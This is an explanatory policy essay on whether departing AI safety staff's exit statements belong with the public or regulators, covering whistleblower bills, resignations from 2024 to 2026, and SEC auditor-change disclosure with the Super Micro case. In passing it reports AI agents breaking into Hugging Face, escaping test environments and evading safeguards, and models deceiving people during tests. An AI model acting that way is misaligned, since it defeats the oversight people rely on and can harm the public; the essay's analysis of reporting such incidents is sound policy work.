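# Public or Confidential: Where Departing AI Safety Staff's Statements to Regulators Should Go

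## What a departing employee's statement is and who could receive it

An exit statement is a written account, by or about a departing employee or adviser, of why that person left and what concerns they had. Company directors and auditors have produced such accounts for decades, in some cases because securities law requires it. The practice is recent and voluntary at AI developers. It mostly involves safety staff, who assess, test or reduce the risks of a developer's models. Their employers are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (AI laws define them by computing power and sometimes also by revenue). Some of these people have left quietly, and a few have published their reasons. An exit statement's routing is the rule that decides who receives it, who may read it, and when.

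Suppose a safety evaluator resigns from a frontier developer because she believes her managers cut a test short to meet a release date. She writes down what happened. Should the public read her account, or only a regulator, or should each get a different part of it?

### The evaluator's statement

The case is invented, but its details are not unusual. Her team in California had planned three weeks of tests on whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks without human help. Management ended the tests after two weeks, and the company released the model on schedule. No harm has followed so far, and she does not know whether the third week of tests would have found anything. She resigned a month after the release. She still holds shares in the company and hopes to keep working in the field.

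Her statement has three parts. In the first, a single paragraph with no technical content, she explains why she disagreed with the release. The second gives technical details about the model: what the tests covered, how the model scored, and the prompts that bypassed its safeguards. The third names colleagues, including the manager who ended the tests and two evaluators who shared her doubts and still work there.

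Publication would hurt different people in each case. The paragraph of disagreement would embarrass the company and expose the writer. The technical detail may include trade secrets (information that has commercial value because it is not known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret). The prompts would be useful to attackers as well as competitors. The names would expose people who have not chosen to speak.

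### Protection for those who report, and no duty to write

As of early December 2026, no law in force or bill pending in the United States or the European Union appears to require anyone to make an exit statement when safety staff leave an AI developer. Legislators have concentrated on protecting people who choose to report. The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) see it as a merit that such a bill "imposes no affirmative obligations on affected companies", because a company complies by not retaliating. The House text on GovInfo covers former employees and former contractors, so it would protect the evaluator after she leaves but would not require her to file anything.

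According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the Act was still pending on 5 November. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast track that a single senator can block. The Act lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress sits in January. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes two other legislative routes: a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill and a set of provisions in the draft Great American AI Act. Both would also protect people who report.

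Other bills put duties on developers, but those duties concern models and incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists a published risk framework and an annual independent audit among the requirements of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Rep. Obernolte's office also lists model cards (public summaries of a model and its tests), incident reports and ongoing assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers proposals ranging from compulsory shutdown mechanisms to a ban on releasing superintelligence. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care and government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The state laws are similar. California's is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois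 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take effect on 1 January 2027. All three combine duties to publish and to report incidents with protection for whistleblowers. European law also protects people who report, but neither it nor the state laws require departing employees to write a statement.

This negative finding is only as reliable as the public descriptions of the bills. In *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, Gold (2026) reported a measure under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Legislators could extend such a law to departures by adding one clause. After the midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought the shape of federal AI legislation was still unclear in their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

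### A breach of the law, or a warning about lawful conduct

The evaluator may have no breach to report. California's law makes the commitments in a large developer's published safety framework binding, so she can report a violation if the framework promised three weeks of cyber testing. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, she is probably warning about something the company was free to do.

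Bullock and Arnold consider a similar hypothetical. A routine evaluation shows that users can talk a new model into planning devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass and publicly misrepresents the test results. Even then, Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. In mid-2025 they doubted that an employee who confidentially told a government agency would have any legal recourse if the company then fired her.

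California law now protects some warnings of danger even when nobody has broken a rule. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, which is too little to meet the financial threshold. The pending federal bill would use a looser standard, a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

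LawAI, a legal research institute, argues against protecting only reports that a company broke its own policies, because that would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. Existing laws that cover warnings without a breach instead base protection on how serious and how likely the risk is. I think LawAI's argument also applies to exit statements, because if only broken promises counted, developers that had promised less would have less to fear from departing employees.

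### Five choices in routing

The departing employee, the employer, or both could write the statement. The employer controls the wording if it writes alone, and a statement from the employee alone gives only one side. Both sides write when a registrant changes its auditor. A registrant is a company that must file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mainly because its securities are publicly traded. The company reports the change on Form 8-K, a public report due within days of certain events, and the auditor supplies a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

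The meaning of a departing employee's silence depends on whether statements are compulsory or voluntary. If twenty evaluators leave in a year, four of them with serious concerns, and only one of the four chooses to publish, readers cannot tell the other three from the sixteen without serious concerns. A rule could require all twenty to file, with a nil return (a required statement that there is nothing to report) from anyone without concerns. The three would then have to choose between disclosing their concerns and filing a false return, though lawyers would probably soon find wording that let them avoid both.

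The employee must next choose a recipient. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes between reporting to the employer, to a governmental body, and to the public, which usually means the press. Legal protection often depends on which of these the employee chooses. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing protections tend to apply if the topic is appropriate and the whistleblower follows the established reporting protocol. So the same statement can be protected when sent to one recipient and unprotected when sent to another. The California provision, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), lists the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company, but not newspapers.

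*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) advises American legislators against protecting public disclosure, because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States, although it acknowledges that international best practice allows it for grave or urgent danger. Illinois may be an exception. According to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page, the state's new law prohibits retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations without specifying who may receive them.

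Statements sent to the same recipient can differ in who may read them and who knows the writer's identity. Anyone can read a public filing as soon as it is lodged with an authority. The recipient of a confidential report knows, or can learn, who wrote it but may not reveal the writer or the content except as the law allows. California's *SB 53*, for instance, exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law. Even the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who wrote it.

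People often confuse confidential and anonymous reporting, but Ganz and Koch want agencies to provide both. A regulator can call a confidential source, check her credentials and ask for the test logs. An anonymous source is better protected from leaks, but harder to question unless the channel carries messages both ways. Anonymity also gives little protection to someone who has just left. If five people knew about the shortened test and one of them resigned last month, the company will guess who reported it.

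Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, draw on cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 to recommend anonymous reporting. All of the cases involve people who came forward, so they are weaker evidence about people who stayed silent but would have reported anonymously.

The timing of a resignation depends on the employee's patience and savings, and only loosely on the hazard. The evaluator's statement comes a month too late to affect the release. A rule could call for immediate publication or give the developer time to repair its safeguards first. Any earlier warnings she gave inside the company also matter, but raising concerns was part of her job, and Ganz and Koch point out that employers may argue such "duty speech" does not qualify for whistleblower protection.

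Finally, a rule has to settle what the writer may withhold and who decides. A statement can be partly confidential. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed an independent organisation for cases where no regulator has the right expertise. It would keep the details secret but could announce that it had received confidential concerns and thought a company was behaving irresponsibly on a given issue. Outsiders could not check its judgement, so they would have to rely heavily on its reputation.

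### Four tests

The choice between these arrangements depends on what signal investors and the public receive, how trade secrets are handled, how the departing employee's career is affected, and how much capacity the regulator has to act.

A resignation can be a costly signal, meaning it persuades because someone who didn't hold the belief it expresses would not give up the job. It can persuade only people who know about it. After Jacob Coxon publicly left Anthropic in September 2026, lawmakers responded more broadly than they had to earlier staff warnings, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same week, however, so the effect of his departure is hard to isolate. Publishing a statement lets outsiders see the signal, but a writer who expects everyone to read her account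 has reason to make it vaguer.

Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a whistleblower law might let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors, and they approve of the federal bill's restriction to government and internal recipients. A confidential statement can include the details needed to check a concern, but a developer free to decide what counts as secret could suppress the concern along with the details.

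A departing employee's career interests include money she has already earned. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 per cent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. They add that workers without US citizenship may lose their visas if an employer fires them for reporting. Keeping a report's authorship secret makes reprisals less likely but harder to prove, because a claimant generally has to show that her report contributed to what the employer did to her.

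The agency also needs staff who can use the statement. Every regulator triages reports, deciding which to pursue. Ganz and Koch want agencies that receive AI disclosures to have access to technical expertise, and Beri and Baker conclude that whistleblower programmes need adequate staff and funding. A confidential report can give test logs to officials with the power to demand answers, but if none of them can interpret the logs, nobody outside the agency will know there was anything to pursue.

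## How AI safety staff have spoken out on leaving, 2024 to 2026

People who leave AI developers over safety have mostly addressed the public, in social media posts, blogs and newspaper essays. No rule governs these statements, so each writer decides alone what to disclose. Until mid-2024, staff leaving OpenAI also had to consider what the company could take from them if they criticised it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

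OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, the threat appears to go back to 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed.

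Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement because he wanted to keep the right to criticise OpenAI later, though he said, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet". He had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams and resigned in April 2024, writing on the forum LessWrong that he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable models. He did not mention the agreement until 11 May, when he disclosed in a comment that the equity he stood to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality he had promised when he joined, so he could not publish internal details.

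Outsiders had no good way to test his complaint about safety, but they could check the exit agreement because hundreds of people had seen it. On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox reported its terms, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Altman said he had not known that the company could claw back equity. Vox later reported evidence that he and other senior leaders had approved the provision.

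Anthropic had removed similar terms from its own severance agreements by July. These changes were voluntary, and Lawfare pointed out at the time that the law still allowed any developer to write such a clause again. In the January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, only Anthropic got full marks for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero.

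Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in the same month as the Vox report. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His criticism was sharper than Kokotajlo's but no easier to check, since he published no documents with it. Fortune (2024) reported before the end of May that he had moved to Anthropic, so a sceptic could discount his criticism as coming from a competitor's new recruit.

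On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked developers to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to create an anonymous process for raising concerns with company boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who shared confidential information about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline. It had earlier given way over a contract that reporters could document, but it conceded nothing about its safety priorities.

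Speaking out does not seem to have ended the signatories' careers. AIWI lists William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler as working at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name while employed at Google DeepMind, still leads a research team there. But they have rare skills that the field is short of, so their example is less reassuring for an evaluator with fewer job offers.

### The statements of 2026

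Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until 9 February 2026, when he published the letter he had sent to colleagues. "The world is in peril", he wrote, from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises" that he did not name. His closest approach to a complaint about Anthropic was that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter for its vagueness and reported that he hoped to study poetry. CNN (2026) noted that he did not say why he was leaving. Anthropic had no specific allegation to answer. It thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

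Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI the same week, in an essay in *The New York Times*. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), she objected to the company's emerging advertising strategy and to ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Her subject was narrower than Sharma's, and readers could see the advertising themselves as it appeared.

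Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training rather than safety. He spent three years on this stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. In his view, both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must reach superintelligence before someone less careful did.

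He alleged no hidden misconduct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later.

Two team leaders at Anthropic quickly corroborated one of Coxon's claims. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but "express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning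 superintelligence. Samuel Marks, the other team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neither endorsed everything in Coxon's posts, and Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. A confidential report could not have drawn this corroboration, because colleagues would not have known about the claim.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he had meant to explain the move later, but Coxon's resignation made him write at once. His evidence was already public. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's models had deceived people online during tests. He thought Anthropic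 had avoided a breach as serious as OpenAI's partly by luck. He worried most that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing", and he called for stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, along with minimum standards for safety frameworks and independent checks on them.

Josh Engels, who had left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August, published his reasons on 12 September. DNA's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that he had enjoyed the work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He too relied on known incidents, which he considered minor individually but alarming as a sign of what companies were about to build on. Bilal Chughtai, from the same part of DeepMind, published his reasons on 14 September. In the long extracts printed in Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*, he says that he "witnessed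 AI development first hand" at Google, but the incident he describes is OpenAI's and he says nothing specific about Google's conduct.

David Robinson, who wrote an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, was closer to the work that an exit statement might describe. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection against any one person's mistake. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Launch dates are public, so anyone can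 check the pace he complained about, but only OpenAI's records could show whether a particular launch got less care than it needed.

### The reaction to Coxon

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days after Coxon posted, they had more than 150 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for Leike's "nearly identical" post and about 1 million for Sharma's letter. View counts overstate the number of readers, but the gap between Coxon's posts and the other two is too large for that to matter much.

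Lichtenberg doubts that the argument made the difference. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them rapidly. He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more credible than Leike, and the next person to resign can't count on a similar audience.

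In Washington, Democrats led the response and some Republicans joined them. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House on AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The more concrete steps concerned other events. The Straits Times reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI to ask about agents that had escaped their test environments or evaded safeguards. Coxon had drawn more attention to AI risk, but he had not described an incident that a senator could ask Anthropic to explain. On 14 September, President Trump said that existing powers were adequate.

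AI-related shares fell worldwide on the same day. A Reuters report carried by CNA linked the fall to company leaders' calls for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made such a call days earlier, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Investors had an obvious reason to react, since these executives decide how much their companies build and buy. Coxon's resignation may have helped prompt the executives to speak, but so may the break-in at Hugging Face, and this evidence is not enough to credit him with the fall.

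### What forfeited equity can show

Suppose two people post the same warning on leaving a developer. One believes it, and the other wants attention or revenge on a manager. Readers can't tell which is which from the text, but they might be able to from what posting it cost. Let speaking out be worth *B* to the believer and *b* to the other person, and let it cost either of them *C* in lost equity. If *b* < *C* < *B*, only the believer will post, and readers can infer sincerity from the lost equity. If *C* is lower than both, either may post, and if it is higher than both, neither will and readers learn nothing from the silence.

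OpenAI's exit agreements pushed *C* close to that last level. Hundreds of people apparently signed, including some who may have had serious concerns, so their silence was weak evidence of what they believed. Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of what his family owned, which is strong evidence of his beliefs. He kept the equity in the end, but this doesn't weaken the inference, because he could not have known in April that the company would back down.

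Coxon made a real sacrifice, but its size is harder to estimate. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, but he did not give its value. If his package resembled the median that Ganz and Koch cite for the company's engineers, six months of equity would have been worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000, and more if the share price rose before Anthropic's planned stock offering. He may well lose more by leaving the industry than he did by giving up those shares. He kept his OpenAI equity, so he still has a financial interest in a company he criticised, though his warning could reduce the value of that equity.

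Coxon's post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the interview, so the forfeited equity cannot explain most of his audience. Engels' rejected offers are a similar signal, but few people will have noticed them. Sharma, Chughtai and Robinson visibly gave up only their jobs, and it is hard to judge how much they lost without knowing what they kept and where they went next.

Making a sacrifice to speak out shows only that the writer is sincere, because someone who is wrong about the danger will give up just as much as someone who is right.

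### Objections to the public statements

Forecasts of extinction cannot be tested in time to be of use. The Next Web makes this point about Hubinger's figure, a personal estimate of something without precedent, and notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. Geoffrey Irving, who once worked at OpenAI and later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Safety Institute, put it at around 50 per cent in *Time*. Informed insiders' estimates differ by a factor of up to five, so they are poor guides to the size of the risk. They are more useful as evidence of what people at these companies think they are doing. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is also about the present, so an auditor could examine it.

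Critics were harsher about the lack of detail. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples for the public or regulators to act on. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and expected the fear to produce terrible policy. She also quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle because he revealed nothing that was not already public.

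Krietzberg is right about the description, but it isn't clear that Coxon had any wrongdoing to reveal. He objected to private companies making this decision alone, and no leaked email would settle whether they should. Forlini concedes that an account without much detail may make it easier for others to come forward, since they would not bear the burden of proof. Benton's decision to write early fits Forlini's suggestion.

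Confidentiality is the other likely reason the statements were vague. Kokotajlo said his obligations limited what he could say. If the evaluator from the previous section published only her paragraph of disagreement because of similar obligations, critics would ask her for evidence too. Public statements have therefore left out most of the detail a regulator would need.

People who leave because they are alarmed are more likely to write posts than people who leave for a better salary, so a reader who follows resignations will overestimate how worried the staff are. The statements of September 2026 were also not fully independent of one another. Coxon's post prompted Benton to write when he did, and Chughtai's post followed Coxon's by days and used much the same language. But Benton and Engels had both left their companies in August, before Coxon posted, so Coxon can have influenced only when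 they spoke, not their decisions to leave.

Evidence from people who stayed is a partial answer. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers (Nolan says more than 1,300), including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately. These signatories were self-selected too. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. That is well below Hubinger's figure but still far from negligible. Neither the letter nor the survey shows how many leavers had serious concerns.

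### Reports to regulators

Press accounts of the 2026 departures describe posts, essays and interviews, but no reports to a regulator. This is weak evidence that nobody made one, since a confidential report would not appear in the press. The known report to a regulator was in July 2024, when OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements with its staff.

It is unclear what the others could have reported, or to whom. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from 16 September, found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no duty to tell the public if no data leaked and no investor or customer was harmed. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is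 material to investors, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a public company in September. Benton's demand for near-miss reports was aimed at this gap. Without a duty to disclose such behaviour, a regulator has no company report to compare with a departing employee's account.

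## Auditor changes: letters to the SEC that anyone can read

When a listed company in the United States loses its auditor, anyone can read the company's report of the change and the former auditor's reply. An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on them. It sees records that investors never do, so its departure may mean it found something wrong, but it may also mean the company found a cheaper firm. The filings should help readers tell which happened.

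### The company's account

The company must report the change under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K within four business days, whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reappointment or was dismissed. It cannot wait until its next annual or quarterly report, according to Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026). Refusing to accept a resignation probably doesn't extend the deadline. Thomson Reuters (2015) cites SEC guidance on departing directors and officers, under which the reporting period starts when the company receives notice, although some companies count from the day their board accepts the resignation.

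Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main body of disclosure rules, requires the company to say whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* warns against vaguer phrases such as "parted ways". The company must also give the date and say whether its board or audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) approved the decision. If the auditor gave an unfavourable opinion in either of its last two annual reports, or expressed doubt in them that the company could stay in business, the company must disclose that too.

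The company must then state whether it had any disagreements with the auditor in the last two financial years or in the months since. Under Item 304, a disagreement is a difference of opinion between the people responsible for the company's financial statements and the people responsible for the audit report. It must concern accounting principles, disclosure in the financial statements, or the scope and procedures of the audit, and be serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in the audit report if the two sides had not settled it to the auditor's satisfaction. An early difference that disappears once someone supplies the missing facts doesn't count. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, however, the company must still report a disagreement that was settled, even if the company gave way.

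Some warnings from an auditor are reportable even if the company accepted them without argument. Item 304 calls these "reportable events", and they arise when the auditor has told the company that:

- it lacks the internal controls needed to produce reliable financial statements;
- the auditor can no longer rely on what management tells it, or is unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements;
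- the audit needs to become much wider;
- new information seriously affects the reliability of an earlier audit report or earlier financial statements.

A company must report an auditor's warning about its controls even if the warning was only spoken. Answers published by the SEC's staff say this applies even if the company fixed the problem before the auditor left. The warning must concern a material weakness, which is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement would not be prevented or caught. A lesser "significant deficiency" does not by itself have to be reported.

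The staff also require a company that had no disagreements to say so in the filing, which is a nil return, but they let a company leave out the subject of reportable events if it had none.

Item 304 does not require the company to explain why the relationship ended, and Thomson Reuters notes that companies frequently leave the reasons out. An investor may therefore learn that a company dismissed its auditor with the board's approval and without any disagreement, but not whether the fee was the reason.

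### The auditor's reply

The company must give its former auditor a copy of this account no later than the day it files. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the account and, if not, which statements it disputes. According to Perkins Coie, the company can file the letter with the original 8-K or add it by amendment within ten business days, and no more than two days after receiving it. The letter becomes Exhibit 16 to the filing.

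An auditor can refuse to write the letter, but the company must then disclose the refusal. If the company later revises its account for any reason, it needs a new letter on the revised version. When the SEC barred the audit firm BF Borgers from practising before it, the agency let the firm's former clients explain the ban instead of filing a letter, according to the staff statement reproduced by Securities Lawyer 101.

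Because the company writes first, the auditor only has to compare a short document with what it knows, not compose an accusation. The company has good reason to be accurate, since a contradiction would be public within days, and neither side needs to publish the records behind the dispute. But the company chooses what to cover beyond the subjects Item 304 prescribes. The auditor's agreement confirms only what the company wrote, and the auditor may know a good deal that the company was free to omit. British law avoids this problem by requiring the departing auditor to write its own statement.

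Companies usually show the auditor a draft and get its approval before filing, according to Thomson Reuters. This catches mistakes, but it also gives the two sides a chance to agree on wording that conceals how serious their dispute was. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies change auditors, ten of them after a serious dispute, and that eight of those ten agree on wording that lets both sides report no disagreement. Readers learn far more from the two filings that report a disagreement than from the other 98, eight of which hide a dispute. The chance of a dispute behind any one of those 98 is about 8 per cent, barely lower than the 10 per cent a reader would have assumed before opening the filing.

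Researchers can calculate the proportion of filings that report a disagreement from Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes Database*, which covers these filings from 2000 onwards, separates resignations from dismissals and includes the auditor's response to the company's account. Even a complete count would miss disputes that the two sides had agreed not to call disagreements. A low figure could therefore mean that auditors and their clients rarely have serious disputes, or that their lawyers word the filings to avoid reporting them.

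A company that reports a disagreement in its filing must also disclose whether it has authorised the former auditor to discuss the matter with the new one, and whether it consulted the new auditor about the matter before hiring it. Cooley adds that the company must repeat its account of the disagreement in the documents it sends to shareholders before annual meetings for at least two years. Debevoise explains that if the new auditor accepts an accounting treatment that the old one rejected, and the matter still affects the accounts, the company must disclose what its financial statements would have looked like under the old auditor's approach, so readers can see the effect in dollars.

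These requirements may change. Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* reports that in January 2026 the SEC announced a review of all of Regulation S-K and took suggestions until April. The CHRO Association later said it expected a proposal in the autumn to streamline disclosure by the largest companies.

### Ernst & Young leaves Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, hired Ernst & Young (EY) as its auditor in March 2023. In late July 2024, while auditing the financial year that had ended on 30 June, EY told the company's audit committee that it was worried about governance, internal controls and the "transparency and completeness of communications to EY". It also warned that the annual report was at significant risk of being late. These details come from the company's 8-K, as quoted in TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns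 as registered public accountant*. In response, the board appointed an independent special committee to investigate.

EY sent its resignation to the audit committee on 24 October, during the audit and before the investigation had finished. Super Micro filed its 8-K on 30 October, the fourth business day after the resignation and the last day the rule allowed.

Super Micro was much franker in the filing than Item 304 requires, because it reproduced EY's reasons. According to the extract in California Insider, EY was "unwilling to be associated" with the financial statements management had prepared. The phrase is almost identical to the wording of one of the reportable events, so a securities lawyer would have recognised it. Longport reported that EY questioned the company's commitment to integrity and ethics and agreed with only some parts of the 8-K. Super Micro also wrote in the filing that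 it disagreed with EY's decision and didn't expect the matters EY had raised to require any restatement (a correction of published accounts) for the 2024 financial year or earlier quarters.

Investors could therefore see what each side claimed and where they differed, but not which communications EY considered incomplete, who had withheld what, or why the special committee's work had made EY more worried. Language this strong is unusual, but Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* describes another example from the same year, in which the accounting firm Barton CPA dropped BorrowMoney.com, a small Florida company, over concerns about integrity.

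Bloomberg's *Super Micro Shares Turn Negative for 2024 After Auditor Resignation* (2024) reported that the share price fell about 33 per cent on the day of the filing and 16 per cent the next day. Together, these falls erased about 44 per cent of the company's market value. The shares ended the second day more than 75 per cent below their March peak, so they had already lost over half of their peak value before EY's resignation became public.

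Some of that earlier decline may have reflected problems that were already public. The annual report was late, and Nasdaq had notified the company in September that it no longer met the exchange's requirements. But investors did not learn about EY's July warning until the end of October, so anyone who bought shares in August or September did so without information that the audit committee already had. An auditor can have serious private concerns for months without triggering Item 4.01, which applies only when the relationship ends.

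Lenders also gave Super Micro more time to provide audited accounts but required it to hold at least $150 million in unrestricted cash, according to Intelligize's description of a loan amendment the company disclosed on 1 November. On 18 November the company appointed the accounting firm BDO as its auditor. *Super Micro just hired a new auditor that might save it* (Gerut, 2024) explained that the appointment improved the company's chances of staying on Nasdaq.

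Super Micro announced in December 2024 that the special committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board but had recommended appointing a new chief financial officer. In February 2025 the company filed its overdue annual report with an audit opinion from BDO. It did not restate earlier results but reported material weaknesses in its internal controls.

The new annual report gave no support to investors who had taken the resignation as a sign of false accounts. But EY had made the narrower claim that it could no longer rely on the people who supplied the figures, and a second firm's later approval of the figures doesn't show that EY was wrong to lose confidence when it did. The reported weaknesses lend some support to EY's concern about controls. Integrity is harder to judge from outside, because the public has the conclusions of EY and the special committee but not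 the evidence either of them used.

### Measuring the effect on share prices

A share price can fall for reasons unrelated to an auditor, so researchers who study such announcements work with abnormal returns. An abnormal return is the difference between what a share actually returned and what it would probably have returned without the news. If *R* is the share's return on the day and *M* is the return of the whole market, then

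abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *bM*)

where *a* and *b* describe how the share usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from trading before the announcement. An event study repeats the calculation for many companies, adds up each company's abnormal returns over a short window, such as the day before the announcement to the day after, and averages the results.

Correcting for market movements is unlikely to matter much for Super Micro. Even if the market had dropped 3 per cent on 30 October and the company's shares usually moved twice as far as the market, that drop would account for only 6 percentage points of the fall, leaving an abnormal return of about −27 per cent.

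Attributing that number to EY's words is much harder. Investors learned on the same day that EY had left, that it had raised concerns in July, and that the company now had to find another firm before it could file its accounts. Quartz reported that the company had until 16 November to give Nasdaq a plan for meeting its requirements, or risk being delisted for the second time in five years. If the 8-K had given no reasons, Super Micro would still have had no auditor and an approaching deadline, so the shares would probably have fallen anyway. The fall is therefore, at best, an upper limit on the effect of the published reasons.

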